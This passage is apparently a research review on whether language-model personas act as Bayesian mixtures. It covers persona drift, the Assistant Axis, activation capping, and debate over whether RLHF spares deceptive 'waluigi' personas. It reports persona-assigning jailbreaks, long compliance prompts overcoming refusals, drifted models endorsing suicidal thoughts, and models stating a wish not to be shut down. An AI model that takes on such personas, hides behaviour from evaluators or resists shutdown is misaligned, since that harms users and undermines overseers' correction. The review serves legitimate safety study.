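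Steering also has effects that changing one prior would not. Very strong steering returned answers to chance level, even after many examples, whereas a high enough prior would make in-character answers nearly certain. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering towards sadness also changed a model's belief in anger. The same formula also fitted a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news sentences, with a correlation of 0.96. The formula may therefore describe learning from examples in general and reveal little about personas.

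### Why later examples may add less

An exponent below 1 has several possible causes. The examples may be redundant, as when ten statements express the same contempt for other people in different words. The evidence may weaken as the well-behaved persona adapts to the text. The model may also give old examples less weight as new ones arrive.

Averaging results can also make a straight line curve. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many contexts. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 in every context, and each example adds 1 nat in half of the contexts and 0.25 nats in the other half. The log-odds of the average probability then rise by 3.0 over the first four examples, but by only 0.9 between the eighth and the sixteenth. Plotting each context separately would show straight lines.

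Researchers can distinguish redundancy, fading and forgetting by using contexts that mix matching and contrary answers, but not contexts in which every answer is in character. In the calculations below, a fresh example supplies 1 nat of evidence for or against the persona. Under fading, the kth example supplies 1/√k nats, and under forgetting, each new item reduces all earlier evidence by 10 per cent.

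| Explanation | Change in log-odds: ten matching, then ten contrary | Change in log-odds: ten contrary, then ten matching | Neutral filler after the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant evidence | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| Redundant examples | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| Fading evidence | +2.4 | −2.4 | No effect |
| Forgetting | −4.2 | +4.2 | Moves the log-odds back towards their starting value |

If the examples are merely redundant, their order still doesn't matter, and a more varied set should straighten the line. The earliest examples have the most influence under fading, while the latest have the most under forgetting or a switching persona.

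The filler test needs a control, because any long insertion might reduce how well a model uses the examples. Putting the same filler before the examples provides that control, since the total length stays the same. If the model is forgetting the examples, filler weakens their effect only when it comes after them, whereas if length itself is the problem, filler in either place may weaken it.

Bigelow and colleagues' questions would suit these tests, because they make sense in any order.

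### Old and new evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of the test with coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave language models a sequence of 100 flips, with a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first 50 and 25 per cent for the rest. An observer who weighs all flips equally would end up estimating the chance of heads at about 50 per cent, whereas one who forgets the early flips would end up close to 25.

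Weighting all flips equally did not account for the models' predictions. A rule that slightly reduces all earlier counts before adding the newest flip fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. This is evidence against the strong claim, because if the coin is fixed, a flip is equally informative wherever it occurs. The result is still compatible with Bayesian inference in general, since a Bayesian who thinks the coin may change also discounts old flips. It favours a latent variable that can change, at least for coins. But the sequence contained a change, and a model might discount less when the evidence is stable.

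Gupta and colleagues also compared describing the coin's bias with showing example flips. When a prompt stated how often the coin lands heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing a few actual flips improved the predictions considerably. If personas behave in the same way, describing a character and demonstrating it can provide very different amounts of evidence, even when a human reader would learn the same thing from both.

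Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's predictions and measure how much accuracy models lose as a result. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 7B's predictions were 0.020 bits per symbol worse than an ideal Bayesian's, and the 14B model's were 0.011 bits worse. Chlon and colleagues first blended each prediction with 1 per cent of a uniform guess to rule out infinite losses. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the observed frequencies, especially when the models had seen few symbols.

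They prove that the expected loss from using a single order equals the loss of a prediction averaged over all permissible orders plus an extra loss, never negative, from using only one of them. A small total loss therefore limits how much predictions can vary between typical orders, but at 0.020 bits their inequality still allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two random orders.

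Such a model may approximate a fixed mixture well on text that nobody selects. But the Behavior Expectation Bounds concern text that a user selects, and a low average loss barely restricts how the model responds to rare orders. A user could choose the order that has the greatest effect.

### Size of the updates

A model may update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave evidence one turn at a time to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models were shown 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50 per cent, and the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 100. Forgetting earlier flips doesn't explain the overshoot, because an estimate based only on recent flips fluctuates more but isn't more extreme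 on average.

Some models, especially the smaller ones, also made different predictions when given the same flips in a single prompt instead of over many turns. In the conversational format, the model's own replies stay in the context, and under a fixed mixture they would count as evidence too. The difference therefore doesn't refute a fixed mixture, but evidence measured in one format may not apply in another.

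Another task closely resembled a mixture of personas, although the personas belonged to users and not to the model. Each simulated user had one of four types of taste in films. The model saw up to 50 of the user's ratings, estimated the type and predicted the rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In an exact mixture it would, because the posterior weights on the types determine the prediction. The models' predictions could be expected to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian reference, since the models received only each type's average ratings and the reference used the full distributions. Still, the beliefs a model reports about a latent variable may not be the weights that govern its behaviour.

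More recent models have similar difficulties. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years on twenty questions and a simulated protein task. Without written reasoning, no model updated its beliefs accurately on either task. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, generally gave probabilities that satisfied basic axioms when asked for them within one dialogue. Such probabilities can still change by the wrong amount in response to evidence.

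### Martingale tests

The martingale property that undermined the waluigi argument holds for the probability of any fixed future event, whether personas are fixed or switch. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the stronger property that, given the data so far, the next observation has the same distribution as one many steps later. This property holds if all observations come independently from one unknown source, as under the strong claim, but fails in a switching model whose current persona differs from its long-run mixture, because the predictions drift towards that mixture.

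Falck and colleagues gave models 50 random zeros and ones, had them continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with the range expected from a reference Bayesian model. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Most results fell within the range when the continuations were 25 symbols long, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the continuations were 100 symbols long.

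When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were sentences about symptoms and disease. In another experiment, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian reference as data accumulated. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples is not Bayesian, but their martingale tests rule out only Bayesian inference about a fixed source whose observations can come in any order. A perfect Bayesian who expected the source to change could also fail the tests.

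The difference between short and long continuations resembles the effect of switching, but a simpler explanation is that small lapses accumulate, as Falck and colleagues point out. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the pattern at each step, it does so at least once in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step ones. A lapse could be a change of source or an error.

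One of their tests, which bears more directly on the question, compares the correlation between neighbouring observations with that between distant ones. Under the strong claim, two observations a hundred steps apart are as closely correlated as two neighbours, because the same source produced both. When the source can switch, the correlation is multiplied by 1 − a − b with each step. At the illustrative rates used earlier (a = 0.001 and b = 0.01), 76 per cent of it remains after 25 further steps and 33 per cent after 100. Tests on short continuations could therefore easily miss rare switches between personas.

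Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary questions instead of random numbers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers still in the context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. When the context already contained five answers that the model had given separately, most of the drift disappeared.

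Switching between lasting personas is an unlikely cause of the drift. For 95 per cent of it to disappear within five answers, the switching probabilities a and b would have to sum to about 0.45, so at least one persona would have more than a one in five chance of being replaced before each answer. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the early answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. A stable average is compatible with both a fixed mixture, where the average is constant throughout, and a switching model, where it is constant once the personas have reached their long-run shares. The correlation between distant answers could distinguish the two.

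### Studies that assume a latent posterior

Some recent work uses the Bayesian description without testing it on ordinary language models. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by a single randomly drawn source. An ideal predictor of such sequences is exactly a mixture of fixed sources. They successfully steered the transformers by choosing prompts that should shift the posterior towards sources with a desired kind of continuation. They also recovered the prior over sources from a transformer's output and compared it with the true prior. These experiments tested the mixture assumption in a setting built to satisfy it, so whether it holds for a chatbot remains open.

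In one of their settings, the source is a table of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next, so the order of the symbols affects the prediction even though the source never changes, as the weak claim allows.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of latent concepts to explain how examples interact with system prompts. They compared prompts that give the model a role, such as a safe assistant, with prompts that give it the task of answering safely. Across several models and four safety benchmarks, adding examples raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0 per cent on average under role prompts and lowered it by 6.6 per cent under task prompts.

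The increase fits the mixture, since examples of safe replies are evidence for a safe persona. The decrease does not follow from it, because the same kind of evidence should also help under a task prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that the decrease occurs because the examples draw attention away from the instruction. The mixture does not include this mechanism, and the rates of safe replies do not show whether any persona's posterior weight changed. Comparing safe examples with neutral text of the same length would help, because neutral text can dilute attention without being evidence for either persona.

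## Persona drift in long conversations

Competition for attention is also a common explanation of persona drift, in which a model moves away from its persona over a conversation, whether or not anyone intends it. In this account, the system prompt that describes the persona receives less attention as the conversation grows. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an early result from 2024, in which Li, Liu and colleagues let copies of LLaMA-2-70B chat with each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. That model is several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the proposed explanation is still current. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which models followed instructions less as conversations got longer, and a study in which they gradually forgot a user's constraints and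 returned to their default way of answering.

Drift has two other possible explanations. If the persona is fixed, drift means that the conversation has supplied evidence for a different one. If the persona can switch, another may also take over without such evidence.

| Situation | Belief about a fixed persona | Switching persona | Fading attention to the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation starts without instructions | Drift if the messages are evidence for another persona | Drift even without such evidence | No drift |
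| Someone adds neutral text | No effect | Movement towards the personas' long-run shares | More drift |
| The user returns to ordinary requests after a long drift | Slow recovery | Quick recovery | No recovery |
| Someone repeats the instructions once | Little effect after a long drift | Large effect | Large effect, until the repetition also recedes |

The column for a fixed persona assumes the strong claim. Under the weak claim, any of these patterns is possible.

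### Locating the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each token, and a list of them can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They used a second language model to judge which answers were in character, and averaged the activations over those answers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

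The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a leviathan, to professional ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. The roles fell in a very similar order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered the same questions without playing a role, their average activation was only 3 per cent of the range from the professional end. On the other leading directions, it was well inside the range.

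The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default answers minus the average activation of the answers fully in character. Projecting a reply's average activation onto this axis measures how close the reply is to the default Assistant.

Lu and colleagues found that steering the models' activations along the axis changed their behaviour. When pushed away from the Assistant end, the models more often adopted a role completely, inventing a name or a birthplace. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, those prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful questions alone.

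The axis also affected pretrained models that had not yet become assistants. Pushing them towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less likely to claim a religious purpose.

### Which conversations drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they wrote five user characters and generated 20 topics per character, which made 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Another language model played the user, and the model being studied received no system prompt.

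With GPT-5 as the user, Qwen 3 32B drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. It drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Lu and colleagues found that all three models consistently drifted in these two kinds of conversation, including when Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophical ones.

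Fading attention to instructions, in its simple form, cannot explain this drift, because there was no system prompt. If the explanation is extended so that a growing context gradually outweighs the effects of post-training, the coding conversations should have drifted too. Both persona accounts can explain why drift differed by topic, since a confession of distress may be evidence for a non-Assistant persona or may make a switch to one more likely.

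Personas are not always stable in coding sessions, however. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions of step-by-step software work. Some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Some began to drift almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely drifted in a test of up to 1,500 steps.

Rare switching could reconcile part of this with the stable coding chats, because a switch that is unlikely within 15 turns can be likely within 1,500 steps. It would not explain the models that drifted immediately. Also, one study measured a position in activation space, while the other measured behaviour.

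### The latest message and the earlier conversation

Lu and colleagues tested how well the user's latest message predicts the position of the model's reply. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a linear regression. The latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's earlier position.

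The 10 per cent figure could be this low even if only the latest message affected position, so it does not by itself show that the earlier conversation matters. For example, the latest message might explain 65 per cent of the variance in position, with the rest being noise. The change in position between two replies would still depend on the previous message as well as the latest one. If the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.55, the latest message alone would explain 10 per cent of the variance in the change.

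The higher figures do not rule out an influence of conversation history either. Messages in a therapy-like conversation resemble one another, so the latest one also indicates what kind of conversation came before it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user is also responding to the model's earlier replies. Including the model's previous position in the regression would separate these influences better, as would testing the same message after different histories.

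Another of their experiments did something close to the latter. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the next answer tended to be harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The effect of the same question therefore depended on the conversation before it. But the role description was still in the context, so the models may have been following it again instead of carrying over a state from the previous turn.

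*Old Habits Die Hard* also reports a test that held the latest question fixed. The main experiments used 100 simulated conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset, with similar questions placed next to each other. The sum of the two persistence frequencies averaged 1.31, where 1 means no carry-over. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the same questions after different preceding behaviour, the sum was between 1.03 and 1.20. Some of the original carry-over may have come from the similarity of neighbouring questions, although the two results cover different sets of models. Shuffling the topics also weakened the carry-over.

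In the same study, the most recent turn had much more influence than the turns two or three steps back. This alone doesn't show that the persona switches, because a fixed mixture also gives a steep decline on the study's measure, which compares an unbroken run of a behaviour with a run whose earliest turn lacks it. In the earlier example, where conversations show a behaviour in either 90 or 10 per cent of turns, the differences for runs of one, two and three turns are 64, 39 and 8 percentage points, even though all turns count equally. Comparing "present, then absent" with "absent, then present" would be a better test, because order has no effect under the strong claim.

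### Holding the activations in range

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which prevents a model from moving too far from the Assistant end. If h is the activation at some layer of the network, v the direction of the axis and τ the lowest permitted position, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. With v scaled to length 1, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5 if τ is 5, while one at position 7 stays where it is. Movement in other directions remains free.

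They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, about where the average default answer lies. Capping worked best when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. In both models, it reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved performance. Given how often these prompts succeed without steering, more than a quarter of them would still work.

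These results come from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller benefit. They also measure resistance to prompts that assign a harmful persona in one step. The evidence on gradual drift consists of individual conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, but with capping it expressed appropriate doubt. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it treated them as a sign of serious distress.

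Capping acts on every token, whatever caused the drift, so it is compatible with all three accounts. It shows that controlling one direction can prevent some of the harmful behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model moved in that direction.

### Debates between language models

Ko and Geiping removed the human user. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one model supporting a proposal and another opposing it. The debaters were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. The main comparison covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1. Claude 4.5 Opus took part only in ten-turn self-play.

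Ko and Geiping represented each reply as an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, to reduce the influence of the debate's subject. The self-play debates started in similar places but then diverged depending on the model. When selected debates were repeated with different random seeds, they ended in similar regions, which Ko and Geiping call "attractor-like basins". Debates between neutral participants also diverged by model, so the assigned disagreement was not the only cause.

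Their measure of separation is weaker than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, and the models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance equals the sum of the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centres, so the score must exceed 1. Even two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. A silhouette analysis, which measures how well points group under given labels on a scale from −1 to 1, gives better evidence. The final replies scored 0.07 when grouped by model and −0.03 when grouped by topic, so the models differ, but the clusters are loose.

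The regions are also broad. From the first turn to the last, the differences between topics shrank in three models and grew in five. The debates kept moving away from their initial topics, so they had not fully settled.

Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok remained the most argumentative, and Nemotron tended towards forceful agreement. Across all the debates, agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1, while rebuttals and hedging became rarer.

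The study defines a debate's end state as wherever the final reply lies, so it gives no rate at which debates enter one. Ko and Geiping describe a much more specific end state, which Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of the model, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to sending symbolic messages. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss".

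Mixed play shows that a partner can change where a model ends up. On average, two models' final replies were 24 per cent closer together than in self-play. The figure ranged from 68 per cent for the pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. But the models were paired from the first turn, so the result does not show that a conversation can leave an end state once it has reached one. Testing that would require changing the partner or the subject after a self-play debate had settled.

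Forgetting the instructions could explain why some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive, but not why models still developed differently in the neutral debates, where they had no assigned position to forget.

### Why self-chat is almost a martingale

No human chooses the messages in self-chat, so it resembles text that a model writes by itself. In such text, the expected weight of a fixed persona stays at its prior, so under the strong claim, average behaviour should be the same at turn 20 as at turn 1. If self-chat were exactly this case, the sharp rise in agreement would contradict that prediction.

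The martingale property would hold exactly if a single model wrote both speakers' lines in one transcript, with every token sampled at the model's own probabilities. In self-chat, however, each copy receives the other's replies as user messages. The property requires the probabilities a model assigns to a user's next message to match those its copy uses to write that message as an assistant, and the two can differ.

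Suppose a copy gives a 1 per cent weight to an effusive persona for itself. Under that persona it predicts that 50 per cent of the user's messages will be effusive, and under its ordinary persona 5 per cent, so its overall prediction is 5.45 per cent. If users wrote effusive messages at that rate, the persona's expected weight would stay at 1 per cent. But if the other copy, writing as a polite assistant, is effusive 30 per cent of the time, the expected weight rises to 3.1 per cent after one message. The other copy's weight on an effusive persona rises in the same way. This resembles an explanation that Ko and Geiping cite for the "spiritual bliss" conversations, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies.

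Different system prompts create another mismatch, because a copy instructed to support free college may not predict the objections its opponent has been told to raise.

Even in the exact case, behaviour can change systematically if a fixed persona acts differently over time, as the weak claim allows. For example, a persona might always begin by arguing and end by agreeing. The probability of eventual agreement would then be high from the start, and this is the probability that would stay constant on average. A 90 per cent rate of ending in "spiritual bliss" is therefore compatible with the martingale property, but not with personas that behave the same way at every turn.

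### Drift that levels off

Drift need not continue indefinitely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of three open-weight models and those of GPT-4.1 at every turn. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a more casual style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals in shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level.

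In the customer conversations, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. This may reflect a lasting difference between each model and GPT-4.1, rather than much drift that then leveled off. The measure also includes every difference in wording, so it cannot isolate a change of persona.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls the models back to an equilibrium. Their evidence is that the divergence tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one. They fitted the formula

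change in divergence = a + b × present divergence

and found negative values of b throughout. But random variation around a constant level, without any restoring force, gives b = −1. An unusually high value is then likely to precede a lower one simply because it was unusual. Several of their estimates are close to −1, including −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.96 for GPT-4.1.

One estimate implies an unstable equilibrium. In the formula, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b. With reminders of the task, the estimate of b for Llama 3.1 8B is −2.44, so the distance would grow by 44 per cent each turn, with values alternating above and below equilibrium. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and having just seven changes per conversation may explain this unlikely estimate.

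The reminders had a more direct effect. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, and another model's ratings of the replies rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The effect was less consistent in the rewriting task, where the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly. In some cases drift resumed after a reminder, which either fading attention or a switching persona would explain.

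Levelling off does not distinguish the persona accounts, because average behaviour can settle in a fixed mixture as well as in a switching model.

### Recovery after drift

In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen 3 32B left the Assistant's usual range and later returned to it. The first message told the model to play a criminal who sells information, and it moved far from the Assistant end and answered harmful questions. It moved further away when the user asked about the character's background, but back towards the Assistant end when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After several explanations, it was in the usual range again, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. It had consistently answered the earlier ones.

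The model could have recovered because it switched personas, or because its attention to the instruction to play a criminal faded. Before the recovery, its position moved in both directions, which fits neither gradual forgetting nor two stable personas particularly well. This suggests that the position depends largely on what the user has just requested. A model with a fixed persona could also move this way if its replies adapt to the request.

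In *ContextEcho*'s long software sessions, a single corrective step, called an anchor, largely restored the intended assistant style. Under the strong claim, one correction should have little effect after hundreds of steps of contrary evidence, unless it supplies as much evidence as all those steps combined. The quick recovery is therefore evidence for a persona that can change or react.

Compaction was less effective and did not reliably reduce the drift. In long sessions, software often compacts the context by replacing part of the earlier text with a summary to save space. If the length of the context caused the drift, shortening it should have helped. A language model has no memory of the session apart from its context, so drift that survives compaction must come from the summary, the remaining text, or the next instructions. The summary may preserve the evidence for a persona even when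 it discards most of the conversation.

### What a position on the axis can show

The Assistant Axis measures how similar a model's activations are to those of its default answers, but it does not identify which other persona is present. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with opening roles, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis is one of their role directions, which together accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies.

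Models at the same position can also have different histories, which the position does not show. The recovered Qwen was back in the Assistant's range, but it refused a harmful question only half the time. Models that received harmful questions without a persona prompt almost never gave harmful answers. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the criminal role seems to have influenced the model's behaviour after its position returned to normal.

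A low position may also reflect the task. If a user asks for a ghost story, the helpful Assistant and a ghost persona can both produce a ghost's voice. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, provides some evidence of this. In its experiments, steering internal features connected with narrative text moved the model along the axis between assistant and role-play. The distinction between the Assistant and another persona may therefore partly be one between answering and storytelling.

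The meaning of a direction may also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions for concepts such as factuality and reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, mostly when it is relevant to the conversation. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points. Lu and colleagues derived their axis from answers to single questions, so a given position on it may not mean the same thing at the fifteenth turn as at the first.

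The average position across conversations is also ambiguous. If it falls halfway to another persona's position, every conversation may have moved halfway, or half of them may have switched completely. The distribution of individual positions would help distinguish these cases, since complete switches should produce two clusters. Even a smooth decline within one conversation would not show that the persona itself had changed, because the posterior weight on a fixed persona can change gradually.

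Capping could provide a more direct test if researchers applied it to only one reply. An uncapped copy of the model would read the same conversation, including the capped reply, and both would continue without capping. If their later positions matched, the lasting effect would come from the text, whereas a difference would mean that something in the stored activations had carried the persona forward beyond what the text conveyed.

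## What post-training changes

Post-training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, before any conversation begins, whereas activation capping acts while the model is running. Both arguments that alignment is fragile assume that post-training reduces the weight of the ill-behaved personas without removing them from the mixture. In Wolf and colleagues' notation, this weight is α, which shrinks but stays positive. In Nardo's account, the waluigis remain. But post-training could also change how each persona behaves, how easily text tells personas apart, or how readily one persona gives way to another.

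### What each change would do

As in Theorem 1, a smaller prior weight lengthens the misaligning prompt only slightly. It shortens recovery by about the same small amount.

Changing a persona's behaviour limits how bad the outcome can get. In the earlier example, a persona that starts at 1 per cent is rude in half of its sentences, and a well-behaved one is rude in one sentence out of 20. If training makes the rude persona rude in only one sentence out of five, no prompt can raise the chance of a rude sentence above 20 per cent. The persona also becomes harder to recognise. It takes four rude sentences instead of two to raise its probability above 50 per cent, and each civil sentence afterwards lowers its log odds by 0.17 nats instead of 0.64.

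A drawback of improving only the well-behaved persona is that any lapse becomes stronger evidence that another persona is speaking. For example, if the well-behaved persona becomes rude only once in 500 sentences, a rude sentence is 250 times as likely under the rude persona, and a single one raises the rude persona's weight from 1 to 72 per cent. This may be one reason Wolf and colleagues estimated a higher β after RLHF, if the estimate is right.

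The table uses the earlier example, in which the ill-behaved persona starts 18 nats behind and each sentence moves it 5 nats up or down.

| Effect of training | Bad sentences needed to pass even odds | Good sentences needed to get back below even odds after 20 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| No change, fixed personas | 4 | 17 |
| Prior weight a thousand times smaller | 5 | 16 |
| Evidence per sentence halved | 8 | 13 |
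| Evidence per sentence doubled | 2 | 19 |
| Personas can switch (a = 0.001, b = 0.01) | 3 | 1 |
| Personas can switch, but turn bad a thousand times less often | 4 | 1 |

Only switching makes recovery quick. Fewer bad replies to ordinary requests could result from a smaller α, a milder persona or a lower a, so safety scores on single questions can't show which of these training has changed.

### Whether training spares deceptive personas

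In RLHF, people rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. According to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, this cannot eliminate deceptive waluigis, because a Bob who secretly loves croissants will denounce them to the evaluators and earn the same ratings as a Bob who hates them. Nardo concludes that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi" and may even make chatbots worse.

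The commenter cfoster0 replied that a persona isn't strengthened by reward it would have received but didn't. Nardo's argument would apply equally to a persona that imitates the luigi and later starts ranting about toaster ovens, which nobody worries about. If a persona never produces text in training that differs from the luigi's, no reward can strengthen it relative to the luigi.

A minimal model shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that training can adjust only the log-odds of the ill-behaved persona, and that each step moves them in the direction that raises the average reward. If the two personas earn average rewards R₋ and R₊, the average reward is αR₋ + (1 − α)R₊, and each step changes the log-odds by

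step size × α(1 − α) × (R₋ − R₊)

A waluigi that gives the same replies as the luigi also gets the same reward, so the last factor is zero. Training then doesn't strengthen the waluigi, as cfoster0 argued, but it doesn't weaken it either, so the waluigi survives as long as it avoids being penalised.

The formula also shows why an openly ill-behaved persona is hard to remove. The updates get smaller as α falls, because a rare persona seldom produces a reply that can be penalised. If the step size and the reward difference are both 1 and the persona starts at a few per cent, α is about 1/n after n steps. It is still about one in a million after a million steps, and training for a thousand times as long adds only 6.9 nats to the well-behaved persona's lead.

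Another commenter restated Nardo's claim with three equally likely characters: Luigi, Waluigi and the openly villainous Bowser. In this example, RLHF eliminates only Bowser. Waluigi's weight then rises from a third to a half, but so does Luigi's, so the odds between them stay the same.

Nardo answered cfoster0 with an analogy in which someone kills the badly behaved characters in a population of 1,000, and the rest see this and become deceptive to survive. But nothing in RLHF shows one persona what happened to another. A commenter also objected that training gradually adjusts a single set of beliefs rather than selecting from a population.

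Nardo's other evidence came from Perez and colleagues, who measured traits such as a stated wish not to be shut down. Most of the measures rose with model size and the number of RLHF steps. But the models stated these preferences openly, so the result suggests that RLHF can strengthen a trait that evaluators don't penalise, not that it strengthens personas that hide their preferences.

Another comment sketched how training could strengthen a hidden persona after all. Suppose one circuit in the network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and bad behaviour when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive in training, rewarding the good behaviour strengthens the whole circuit, including its untested response to negative values. The commenter had found neurons in GPT-2 that normally take only small negative values but become positive after certain unusual inputs.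 A simple control system also failed when an extra input moved far from its training value. Someone replied that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. The commenter presented the full mechanism only as a conjecture.

If deceptive waluigis survive, they are not the personas that Theorem 1 describes. The theorem requires a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and evaluators would notice and penalise such a component whenever it appeared. A persona that escapes all penalties must behave well after nearly every prompt used in training.

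### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as inference about a character. In their account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant's reply and takes it from those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation conditions it further. They argue that a long series of examples of compliance in a conversation can overcome a model's refusals because the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request.

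Marks and colleagues describe a strict version, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, in which training changes only how much weight each hypothesis gets. They consider this view somewhat too strong. They also point out that no persona from pretraining knows the format in which Anthropic's models call software tools, so post-training has to teach the Assistant something new.

The strict version also predicts that users would need much longer prompts than the experiments suggest. If each of 100,000 training replies supplied 0.01 nats of evidence against an ill-behaved persona, that persona would fall another 1,000 nats behind. At 5 nats per sentence, a user would need 200 more bad sentences to make up the difference. Wolf and colleagues' chat model began behaving badly after about three. Either the training replies provided very little evidence about that persona, or training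 reduces weights much less efficiently than Bayes' rule would, as in the minimal model.

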